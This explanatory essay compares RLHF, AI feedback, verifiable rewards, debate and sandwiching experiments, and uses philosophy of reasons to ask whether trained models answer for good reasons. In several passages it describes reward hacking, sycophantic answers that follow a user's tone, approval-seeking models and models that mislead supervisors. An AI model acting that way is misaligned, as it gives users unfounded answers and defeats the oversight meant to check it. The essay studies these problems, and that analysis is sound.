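# How debate, human labelling and recursive reward modelling compare in producing answers that respond to good reasons

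## From judgement to training signal

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but not the habit of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B after pre-training alone. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the rights of plant breeders. Developers next show the model examples of good answers, then train it on judgements. A person or another model judges each output, and an algorithm uses thousands of these judgements to adjust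 the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

Depending on the method, the judge may read the output alone, read it alongside another model's critique, or follow two AI systems as they argue about it. Researchers mostly ask whether the judge's verdicts are correct. A separate question is whether the trained model gives an answer because good reasons support it, and would answer differently if the reasons were different. A model can be right by luck or habit, and it can convince a judge when it is wrong.

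### One question through the chain

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. A user asked, "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that, as of its last update, the president was Cyril Ramaphosa. It added that political positions change and suggested checking the latest sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

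That gives a question and two outputs. A second AI system could have helped the judge at this point, for example by pointing out that Zuma resigned in 2018. Ordinary labelling offers no such help, so the judge goes straight to a verdict, here a preference for one output over the other. Training software converts verdicts into a reward, a number that stands for how good an output is, and uses it to update the model. The updated model is more likely to write answers like the preferred one.

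The comparison label records only which answer the annotator chose, not why. The annotator may have preferred the second answer because it names the right man, or because it is longer, more polite or more candid about its limits.

### How RLHF turns comparisons into rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use human judgements to update a model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, annotators rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Developers then merge the rankings where several people judged the same output, train a reward model on the results, and fine-tune the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores more highly. The labels are usually comparisons because, as Liu and colleagues observe, people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal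 one.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every output the language model tries. People could not judge that many, so a reward model provides the scores. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established the standard method, used human comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, according to Lambert. Once trained on these comparisons, its reward model could score any text in place of the annotators. Engineers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number.

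Training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952 about how hidden quality shows up in comparisons. Each answer has a hidden score, and the wider the gap between two scores, the more reliably the judge prefers the higher one:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,\,y_c)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,\,y_c)} + e^{r_\theta(x,\,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

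Here $x$ is the question, $y_c$ the answer the judge chose and $y_r$ the answer the judge rejected. The sign $\succ$ means "the judge prefers the left to the right", and $P$ is the probability of that preference, given $x$. The score that the reward model gives to answer $y$ is $r_\theta(x,y)$, and $\theta$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters. The constant $e$ is about 2.718, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss, which training tries to make small on average over all the comparisons, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

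$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.2. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the reward model assigned a probability of 73 per cent to the annotator's choice, the Ramaphosa answer. The loss is 0.31. With the two scores swapped, the gap would be −1, the probability 27 per cent and the loss 1.31. A gap of 3 in favour of the Ramaphosa answer would reduce the loss to 0.05. Training adjusts $\theta$ to widen the gap in favour of whichever answer the annotator chose, and the pressure to widen it is strongest where the reward model scored the other answer higher.

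The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 produce the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. A score alone therefore doesn't show whether an answer is good, and training treats the better of two bad answers the same as the better of two good ones.

The loss's dependence on gaps also affects whether a reward model learns to respond to good reasons. Liu and colleagues write a simple reward model as a weighted sum of features of the text, so its loss depends only on features in which the two answers differ. In a simplified version of the South African case, there are two such features: whether the answer names the president, and whether it advises the reader to check. The preferred answer does both and the other does neither. A reward model that puts a weight of 1 on naming the president and 0 on the advice has a gap of 1 and a loss of 0.31. A model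 with those weights reversed has the same gap and loss, so this comparison cannot distinguish the two models. Distinguishing them requires pairs in which the features do not appear together, such as a blunt right answer and a courteous wrong one, and an annotator who picks the right answer.

Some labels hold slightly more information. *RENEW* (2026) sets out a format with three values, one for each option and one for a tie. *UltraFeedback* (2023) subtracts a margin from the gap, based on how far apart the two texts' ratings were, so that a clear win has to produce a wide gap. If seven out of ten annotators prefer the same answer, developers can train on either the majority choice or the 70 per cent figure, and Coyne points out that the majority choice carries less information. But strength of preference and degree of agreement don't show why annotators chose an answer, and annotators who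 agree may have different reasons or share a bad one.

With the reward model in hand, developers train the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of policy. The aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, which assigns a probability to every possible answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training questions and over answers drawn from the policy. The model as it stood before this stage is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from that starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Say the model begins equally likely to give either of the two answers, and keep the gap of 1. With $\beta$ at 1, the best policy under this formula gives the Ramaphosa answer 73 per cent of the time. With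 $\beta$ at 0.25 it does so 98 per cent of the time.

The penalty is a precaution, since the reward model only approximates the judge. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy that drifts too far may exploit the reward model's weaknesses without getting any better, which researchers call reward hacking. The reward also normally applies to a whole response, so a bad argument for a true conclusion gets a single score for both. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on the same labelled pairs, without a separate reward model.

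### AI judges and answer checkers

The formulas don't require a human judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes the comparison. The term comes from Constitutional AI, a method developed by the AI company Anthropic. The judging model receives a question, two answers marked A and B, and some principles from a written list, and it picks the answer that is better and closer to the principles. Earlier systems checked which letter the model assigned the higher probability. Lambert writes that it is now more common to have the model explain its reasoning before it chooses. RLHF then continues as usual, with the model's choices in place of human ones, so the reward model may receive only a single letter even when the judgement was well argued.

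AI labels are attractive largely because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs around a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he considers human labels noisy but not very biased, and AI labels consistent but biased. For example, models tend to prefer their own responses to those of other models. Bias is the worse fault here because random errors tend to cancel out over many labels, whereas a reward model learns a consistent preference for the wrong feature as readily as for the right one.

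An AI judge can also work from a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular question. Lambert reprints one set of instructions for writing rubrics on science questions. The instructions specify seven to twenty weighted items and suggest including one for reasoning that comes before the final answer. A rubric can thus give the judge some of the good reasons to look for, but only those its author thought of beforehand.

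Some questions need no judge because a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such a program in place of the reward model. In Lambert's example, the model has to find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The checker compares the number the model has put in a marked box with 77, and the reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the checker runs the model's program on inputs whose correct outputs are known. For example, a function for Fibonacci numbers has to return 55 for the tenth. In training, the model generates many answers and is shifted towards the correct ones, and the process is repeated, often on the same problems.

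This removes the judge's taste from the training signal, along with any check on how the model reached its answer. A response that counted 9 as a prime and left out 2 and 7 would also arrive at 77 and earn the same reward of 1. Checkers also have faults. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a checker as a noisy channel, with separate error rates for accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes a model that earned its reward by giving the answer early, without detailed reasoning.

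RLVR also can't be used where no checker exists. In another of Lambert's examples, a student asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, and someone has to judge whether the answer is clear, accurate and complete. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made RLVR famous in 2025, therefore combined verifiable rewards with reward models trained on preferences.

### When the judge cannot tell

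RLHF relies on a human's ability to judge an output's correctness or value, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) stress in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. Most people can check who is president of South Africa, but far fewer can tell whether a long proof holds or whether advice on a rare illness is sound. When a judge prefers a plausible error to a correct answer she cannot follow, training raises the error's score, because the loss function has no term for truth.

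*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably even after they reach broadly human-level performance, including when a model is trying to mislead its supervisors. The paper studies this problem using Ajeya Cotra's experimental design, called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the results are then checked by experts or against an answer key.

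In one trial, five people per task answered 100 multiple-choice questions with an unreliable chatbot to consult. One task used specialised exam questions, and the other used questions on stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit. The participants beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. So a weaker judge can get good answers from a source she has no grounds to trust. However, the trial didn't train the chatbot on the participants' answers, so it doesn't show how well such judgements work as a training signal.

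The methods differ mainly in what the judge sees. In direct human labelling, people rate or compare outputs without help from another AI system. In step labelling, or process supervision, people mark each step of the model's reasoning as correct or not, so the 9 among the primes would count against the response. A critique is a text, usually written by a model, that points out flaws in an output before the judge decides. Recursive reward modelling repeats this kind of help in rounds. Models trained in one round help people evaluate the harder outputs of the next, and people train these helpers in the same way. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, and each is rewarded for winning. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for one answer without an opponent.

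### Where reasons drop out of the chain

Good reasons can be missing from what the judge sees. The answer "Jacob Zuma" came with no reasons at all, and an answer checker checks only the final boxed answer. Even a response full of argument may leave out what led the model to its answer, so that the judge weighs something other than those reasons. Critiques and debate are meant to show the judge more of the relevant considerations.

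A judge who knows the reasons may still ignore them. The annotator in the PRISM case could have known who was president and still chosen an answer for its courtesy. Longer and better-informed arguments do not solve this problem, and a hurried judge may skip more of them.

A judge may weigh every consideration correctly and still record only "second answer preferred", which is all the reward model learns from. Step labelling records more, with one mark per step. A debate that ends with only the name of a winner records no more than a preference label does, however good the arguments were.

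Training is the last step at which information about good reasons is lost, because the policy receives only a score for satisfying a judge or a model of one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the AI system under oversight as maximising a score for how far it persuades the judge. This gives the policy an incentive to find sound reasons if those are what persuade the judge, but training will teach confident phrasing if that works as well and is easier to produce.

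## What it means for an answer to respond to good reasons

A judge can give a model's answer a high score even if the model didn't reach that answer for good reasons.

Suppose a company tests a heart drug on 1,000 patients, half of whom take the drug and half a placebo. In each group 50 patients die, but the company's analysts leave out 20 treated patients who died in the first week, on the grounds that the drug had no time to work. They don't exclude early deaths from the placebo group, and they report 30 deaths among 480 treated patients, or 6.25 per cent, against 10 per cent on placebo. A user who has seen only a headline gives a language model the full trial report and asks, in a doubtful tone, whether the trial shows that the drug lowers mortality. The right answer is no, because 10 per cent of the patients in each group died.

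Answer A is "No. The analysis leaves out 20 treated patients who died in the first week." The model answered no because of this omission. Answer B is also no, but its reason is the false claim that the patients knew who was getting the drug. Neither they nor their doctors knew. Answer C is a fluent, confident yes. Answer D matches A word for word but comes from a different model, which answered no because the user sounded doubtful, not because of the omission.

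A program that checks only the verdict would reject C and reward the other three equally. A judge who compares the stated defect with the trial report could also mark B down. But nobody can separate A from D by reading them. A reward is a function $r(x,y)$ of the question $x$ and the answer $y$, and here both are the same, so

$$r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_D) = 0, \qquad \sigma(0) = 0.5$$

whatever the reward model's parameters. A perfect judge with unlimited time would do no better. Nor would critics or debaters who had only this text to go on, since anything they could point out about A they could equally point out about D. Training would then raise the probability of the same words in both models, and in D's model that can strengthen the habit of following the user's tone.

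The limit applies to a reward for a single text. If a confident user asked about the same flawed trial, D's model would answer yes and lose the reward. A set of questions can therefore distinguish the two models, provided the flaws in the trials vary independently of the users' tone. But two models that give the same answers to every training question will still receive the same rewards, even if they reach those answers in different ways.

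### Good, stated and operative reasons

Philosophers of action have long drawn similar distinctions for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. In its example, a finance minister taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. A corrupt minister might bring in the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. She does what the good reasons favour, but not because of them. If she gave a speech about child obesity, it could match an honest minister's speech exactly, as D matches A.

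A good reason here means a normative reason, a consideration that really counts in favour of an answer. The 20 missing deaths are a good reason to say no. Philosophers tend to hold that only facts can be normative reasons, so B offers no good reason, because it cites a defect the trial doesn't have. A stated reason is whatever the output offers in support of its answer, true or false. An operative reason is a consideration that led the model to its answer, and it corresponds to a person's motivating reason.

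Judith Thomson imagined someone who comes home, flips a light switch and, through a freak coincidence, burns a neighbour. Many people find it hard to accept that she ought to have left the switch alone, and some philosophers conclude that a fact bears on what a person ought to do only if it is available to her. It makes sense to judge a model in the same way, by the good reasons it could have found in the question, in the material supplied with it or in what it learned during training. If the company had hidden the exclusions, a yes could have been a reasonable response to the report, though a mistaken one.

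People can also have two reasons and act on only one. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, someone vacuums early in the morning, knowing that she will have no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Her knowing both things doesn't settle whether she is acting on both or only one. Donald Davidson relied on this point in 1963 when he argued that the reasons for which people act are causes of what they do. Similarly, D's model has access to both the omission and the user's doubt, but only the doubt has any effect.

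### What it takes for a belief to rest on a reason

Epistemologists study the same gap in beliefs. Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* describes two students, Anna and Barry, who have both done exceptionally well in their coursework and expect a top grade. Anna expects it because of her results, while Barry expects it because he hopes for it. They have equally good evidence, yet Anna's belief seems better. Only her belief stands in the basing relation to that evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, this relation holds between a reason and a belief when the person holds the belief for that reason.

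On most accounts of basing, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes or sustains the belief. But a reason can cause a belief in the wrong way. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man suddenly believes that he sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. He then believes that his leg hurts. The first belief helped to cause the second but is not evidence for it.

A model could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the company discloses the exclusions in a long footnote, and the model tends to answer no when a report has a long footnote. The omission then causes the answer, because without it there would be no footnote and the model would answer yes. But the answer isn't based on the missing deaths as evidence, since a harmless footnote of the same length would have had the same effect.

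Kevin McCain's solution is to count only direct causes, which excludes Sylvia's case because the scalding comes between her and the belief. But a conclusion is then no longer based on the early steps of an argument, which would be a problem for a model that first detects the missing deaths, then recalculates the death rate, then answers. John Turri instead requires that the reason cause the belief in a way that manifests one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of inferring in a certain way. This suits long reasoning better because it can accept the route through the recalculated death rate and exclude the one through the footnote. However, someone still has to decide which of a model's habits count as ways of handling evidence.

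Other accounts would count D as responding to good reasons. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, mentions one that appeals to what people would say in defence of their beliefs if asked, and D already gives the right defence. On the doxastic account, basing depends on whether the reason seems good to the believer, but D's model might classify the omission as a serious flaw and still have followed the tone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also has a counterexample about a person, in which Ezekiel, a cult member, accepts his leader's claim that belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. It would be strange to conclude that all his other beliefs now rest on his belief in God.

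The hardest case for the causal view is Keith Lehrer's superstitious lawyer. His client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes the client committed an eighth. The lawyer's tarot cards indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth, and he believes them. He then finds a complicated argument from the evidence that proves this. He sees that the argument works, but the crimes are so horrible that without the cards he could not accept its conclusion. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because the cards alone had caused the belief.

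Goldman's view is more useful for comparing oversight methods. If the cards had pointed the other way, the lawyer would have believed his client guilty even though he had the same sound argument, so a user who relied on his opinion would in effect be relying on the cards.

### Recognising a reason and acting on it

So far the question has been whether one answer rests on one reason. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask how dependable the connection between reasons and actions has to be for a person to be morally responsible. They hold that a person is responsible for an action when the process that actually led to it, such as ordinary deliberation, is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. They call this process a mechanism.

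Responsiveness has two parts. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the ability to choose according to them. A model that lists the missing deaths among the trial's weaknesses but still concludes that the drug works is receptive to the omission without reacting to it.

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish three grades:

- **Strong responsiveness.** Whenever there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the person recognises it and does otherwise. This asks too much for responsibility, because someone who knows she should stay at work and goes to the cinema would escape blame.
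- **Weak responsiveness.** There is at least one possible situation in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise and the person, using the same mechanism, does otherwise. This asks too little. A model that approved every trial except one in which the whole treated group died would qualify.
- **Moderate responsiveness.** The person recognises reasons in a regular, intelligible pattern and reacts to at least one sufficient reason to do otherwise. Someone who sees that 20 missing deaths undermine a trial should also see that 40 do.

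The moderate grade thus sets a much stricter condition on receptivity than on reactivity. Fischer and Ravizza think that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any. *Revising Reasons Reactivity (2014)* discusses Alfred Mele's objection that this reactivity condition is inadequate. Mele describes an agoraphobic man who won't leave his house, even for his daughter's wedding next door, but would run out if the house caught fire. The fact that he would flee a fire hardly shows that he was able to go to the wedding.

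The imbalance is harder to defend for AI oversight than for blame. Someone who recognises good reasons but usually ignores them may still deserve blame. But a user with a medical question needs a model that regularly reacts to the reasons it recognises, at least across the kinds of question she asks. Measured this way, reason-responsiveness is a matter of degree. One model may catch omitted deaths in nearly every trial report, while another catches them only when the report puts them in its first paragraph.

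### When a backup would have given the same answer

A reason-responsive output changes when the good reasons change and stays the same when only irrelevant features change. Cases that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969 are a problem for any such definition. In one, Jones decides to do something for his own reasons. Unknown to him, Black is ready to force the same decision if Jones wavers. Jones doesn't waver, so Black does nothing. Jones acted on his own reasons, but his decision would have been the same even if those reasons had changed.

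Suppose a third model reads the trial report as A's model does and says no because of the omission. It also has a second process that changes its answer to no if the data would otherwise lead it to say yes and the user sounds doubtful. This process has no effect in the case of the flawed trial, because the omission already leads the model to say no.

To test the models, we need a sound trial for comparison. Suppose the company counts everyone and finds 30 deaths among all 500 treated patients, against 50 on placebo. The right answer is now yes, and the three models would answer as follows.

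| The company's analysis | User's tone | Omission decides (A) | Tone decides (D) | Omission decides, tone on standby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits 20 early deaths | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Counts everyone | Doubtful | Yes | No | No |
| Omits 20 early deaths | Confident | No | Yes | No |
| Counts everyone | Confident | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The original question is in the top row. The standby model's answer stays no when only the trial is corrected or only the tone is changed. It becomes yes only when both change, so someone who varied one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

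Fischer and Ravizza avoid this problem by holding fixed the mechanism that actually operated and asking how it would have responded. In the top row, that mechanism was the reading of the trial data. With the standby switched off, a corrected trial would have produced a yes, so the original no does depend on the omission. McCain's theory includes a similar test of whether a person's reasons would have been enough to cause the belief without its other direct causes.

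Marshall Swain's theory instead counts too many reasons. To explain how the lawyer's belief could rest on his argument, Swain counted a reason as a basis if it would have caused the belief had the actual cause been absent. By that rule, the third model's answer would also rest on the user's tone, though the tone had no effect on it. Joseph Tolliver made a similar objection, using the example of a student who measures a pendulum's length and from it calculates the period, the time of one swing. He argued that Swain's theory also makes her belief about the length rest on the period, which gets her reasoning backwards.

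A better definition refers to the process that produced the answer. An answer is reason-responsive if that process would have produced a different answer if the good reasons had been different, and the same answer if only irrelevant features had changed. This is harder to test than the simple version. If the omission and the tone had both caused the "no" in the top row, with each sufficient on its own, the model's answers in all four rows would be the same as if the tone had an effect only when the omission was absent. Distinguishing these two cases requires evidence about what happens inside the model.

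How much this matters depends on whether we are judging an answer or a model. The third model's answer to the original question rests on a good reason, but the model is still defective because its answer to a doubtful user will be that a sound trial is unsound. Developers train and release models, so how a model responds across many cases usually matters more to them than how it reached a single answer. But a signal that rewards single answers can miss the defect entirely.

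### Approval as the wrong kind of reason

The user's doubt had nothing to do with the trial, but it gave D's model a reason of sorts to say no, since people often like to hear that they are right. *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (Hieronymi, 2005) argues that the usual definition of a reason, as a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude, fails to distinguish two sets of considerations. Gava's *Hieronymi, The wrong kind of reason* summarises her proposal as the claim that reasons are considerations that bear on a question. The right kind of reason for an attitude bears on a question where settling the question amounts to having the attitude. Settling whether the drug trial is sound amounts to having a belief about it, so the missing deaths are the right kind of reason for that belief.

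Hieronymi calls a reason for a belief constitutive if it bears on whether the belief is true, and extrinsic if it bears only on whether the belief would be good to have. *Constitutive and Extrinsic Reasons (2005)* illustrates the second kind with an offer of a million dollars to believe that grass is blue. The money is a reason to want the belief, but it has no bearing on the colour of grass.

The problem first arose in the theory of value. On one view, which Lord and Sylvan (2019) describe in *Reasons*, a thing's being valuable consists in there being sufficient reasons to have a favourable attitude towards it. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen challenged this view with the example of a demon who will punish people unless they admire him. The threat seems to be a reason to admire the demon, but it doesn't make him admirable. Persson, in *Primary and Secondary Reasons*, replies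 that such considerations are really reasons for wanting or trying to have the attitude. Philosophers still disagree about which description is correct, but on both views the threat doesn't show that the demon has any merit.

Likewise, the prospect of a judge's approval is a reason to write "no", but it isn't evidence about the trial. Writing an answer is an action, and people sensibly do many things for approval. The problem is that the user takes the answer as information about the drug, when an answer that followed her tone contains only what she put into the question.

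If the judge were a statistician who had checked the trial, however, her opinion would be evidence. A model could reasonably give it weight because she had looked at the deaths, whereas the same opinion from someone who had read only the headline would add nothing.

A model trained on judgements can still answer for the right kind of reason, even though its training rewards approval. Suppose a model learns to look for excluded patients because judges approved of answers that found them. Approval then explains why the model has the habit, but in a given case the missing deaths lead it to say no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recognises reasons that explain an action without having motivated it, and the history of training can be such a reason.

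Another model might learn to predict what the judge will like and to mention excluded patients when that is likely to please. Julia Markovits gives the example of a man who runs into a burning house to save a child, but only because he expects praise and a reward. The child's danger moves him in one sense but not in another, because he would presumably stay outside if nobody were going to reward him. The two models differ in a similar way, but they give the same answers as long as every judge in training notices the exclusions. If a judge were impressed by the flawed trial, the model that looks for exclusions would still answer no, while the one that predicts approval would answer yes.

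### Whether language models have operative reasons

All of this assumes that something in a language model can serve as an operative reason. Some philosophers and AI researchers deny this, on quite different grounds.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that norms cannot govern a model trained by RLHF. To be governed by norms, a system must treat some boundaries as beyond any trade-off and stop when it is about to cross one. Sarma contrasts a pilot who stops relying on instruments that give conflicting readings with an autopilot that keeps optimising. On this argument, RLHF rules out such boundaries because it compresses accuracy, politeness, brevity and safety into a single number.

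Sarma is right about the compression, but a number used to adjust a network doesn't determine what the adjusted network does. Training on the same number could produce A's model or D's. The drug question calls for an answer that depends on who died and whether the company counted them, not for a boundary beyond trade-offs.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, objects on social grounds. On this account, making a claim means taking up a position among people who can challenge it, demand reasons for it and hold the speaker to it. Fenoglio argues that language models occupy no such position and that no behaviour could show that they do, but leaves open whether future institutions might give AI systems one. If Fenoglio is right, neither A's model nor D's has committed itself to anything. However, Fenoglio accepts that models can have internal states that causally affect their outputs,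 and the difference between A and D is causal in this way.

In one experiment in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), language models recommended ways to make compiled programs run faster and explained why these should work. About 72 per cent of the recommendations succeeded, but only 41 per cent of the explanations matched what happened in the machine. In one case a model recommended vectorisation, which processes several numbers at once, saying it would reduce failed look-ups in the processor's fast memory. The program did run faster, but not for that reason. The pattern reversed in a second task, choosing settings for training machine-learning models, where 90 per cent of the explanations were right but only 60 per cent of the actions succeeded. Chacón Sartori concludes from these results that the outputs systematically lack a proper basing relation,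 the link between a conclusion and the reasons it is based on.

The compiler result shows that answers like B, which are right but badly explained, occur in practice. It doesn't rule out that the models had relevant reasons for their recommendations. A model may recommend vectorisation because similar programs in its training data ran faster with it, which is a decent reason, and then give a mistaken account of the hardware. The experiment compared the explanations with what happened in the computer. To find out whether the recommendations depended on the explanations, one would have to change the considerations cited in the explanations and see whether the recommendations changed too. Chacón Sartori acknowledges that two domains can show that a pattern is possible but not how common it is.

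In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish a thin sense of "rational", in which a system does what it is supposed to do, from a richer one, in which its behaviour arises properly from internal states such as beliefs. Something can carry information without having beliefs, as snow does when it holds animal tracks. They argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. Pre-training selects a model's internal states for predicting text, and a false state can do that well, so a model with only pre-training may have no beliefs. Human feedback can reward truthfulness, and the states it selects may then count as beliefs.

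A judge who can't spot the missing deaths rewards convincing answers, whether or not they are true. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, the quality of oversight may therefore affect whether a model has beliefs at all, as well as whether those beliefs are accurate.

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) credits models with more responsiveness to reasons. She is a functionalist, so she defines mental states by their causal role, whatever they are made of. She says current models arguably already show some responsiveness, and that Fischer and Ravizza's weak grade is sufficient. Her evidence includes how models balance instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, which conflict when, for example, someone has to comment on a friend's mediocre novel. She says no fixed rule could settle such cases, so the model has to track the user's reasons.

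The weak grade is easy to meet, though. Even D's model would meet it if judged by behaviour alone. When the trial is sound and the user is confident, as in the bottom row of the table, the model says yes, and there is sufficient reason to say yes. But it says yes because the user is confident, which we can't tell from a single situation.

### The functional reading

A functional sense of "operative reason", less demanding than Sekatskaya's, is enough for comparing oversight methods. A consideration is operative for a model's answer if the process that produced the answer depends on it systematically, both when the consideration varies and when the features that accompany it vary. The missing deaths meet this condition for A's model, as does the user's doubt for D's model. This definition doesn't require the model to be conscious, have beliefs or bear responsibility for what it writes.

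The main argument for the functional reading is that it captures the difference users and developers care about without having to settle the philosophical ones. Someone who agrees with Fenoglio that no model can make a commitment can still agree that one model would change its answer if the company had counted everyone and the other would not. Training could also plausibly change this difference, and experiments could detect it by measuring how sensitive a model's answers are to reasons and how well its stated reasons match the reasons that actually produced the answer.

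One drawback of the functional reading is that a thermostat would qualify as having an operative reason to switch on the heating, because it depends systematically on temperature. Another is that the reading doesn't capture a distinction drawn in *Epistemic Reasons II* between Bobby, who expects to see an old friend because a fortune cookie said so, and Jessie, who holds groundless beliefs because of a brain lesion. Bobby has a bad reason, while Jessie's beliefs have a cause but she has no reason for them. The functional reading therefore doesn't determine whether the user's doubt is a bad reason for D's model or merely a cause. The comparison doesn't depend on the answer, since the doubt doesn't support the verdict on the drug in either case.

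A functional test also needs someone to specify beforehand which considerations are good reasons. In the drug trial, the standard comes from statistics, and no competent reader thinks that a user's tone bears on how many patients died. On questions where informed people disagree about what counts in favour of an answer, there would be no agreed right answers to put in the table.

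## Tests of whether the reasons matter to the answer

The most common test in oversight research checks only whether the verdict is right. Researchers take questions with known answers (the ground truth), such as the drug-trial question, and count how often a judge or a model gets the verdict right. This test detects the error in answer C, the confident yes, but not B's false reason or the influence of the user's tone on D.

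### Checking the verdict

In the full sandwiching design, Bowman and colleagues also want experts to review the model's behaviour once the non-experts are convinced that it does the task reliably. The experts would compare that behaviour with that of a model trained under expert supervision. Researchers would then repeat the exercise with improved oversight methods. An expert who reviewed answer B would probably notice that the patients didn't know who was getting the drug.

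In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with an answer key, which contains no reasons. They also excluded one person in each group of five from the gains they reported, because that person did better alone than the model did and so didn't fit the design.

The trial didn't score reasons, but some participants invented ways of checking them. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation between questions. This removed their earlier remarks, which could matter because the model tended to go along with their misunderstandings. Someone who got a "no" after expressing doubt and a "yes" after a reset would have found the fault in D's model. Others, who had questions about a long story, asked for a quotation from it, which is a good defence against answers like B.

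These checks often failed. On exam questions from the MMLU collection, help from the model raised participants' average confidence from 54 to 80 per cent but their accuracy only from 57 to 75 per cent. Participants also sometimes accepted confident false claims that they lacked the knowledge to check. Even when their combined vote gave an MMLU answer the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, the answer was wrong 19 per cent of the time.

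### Measuring whether the truth pays

A useless oversight method can also have high accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine one named OpenTrust, in which an AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on school maths problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time. A judge who always believed it would have been right equally often, but would have believed it just as readily when it argued for a wrong answer.

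Their alternative is the agent score difference (ASD). It compares how well a system does by arguing for the true answer with how well it does by arguing for the false one:

$$\mathrm{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot$$

Here $p_\top$ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after hearing the system argue for it, and $p_\bot$ is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after hearing the system argue for that one. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If $p_\top$ is 0.8 and $p_\bot$ is 0.6, the ASD is 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1 and the ASD is 0, so the system gains nothing by telling the truth.

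Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also model how a system might respond to this incentive. The probability that it argues for the truth is

$$q_\top = \frac{e^{\mathrm{ASD}/\beta}}{1+e^{\mathrm{ASD}/\beta}}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means that the system follows the incentive more closely. An ASD of 0.29 gives 57 per cent with $\beta$ at 1 and 95 per cent with $\beta$ at 0.1.

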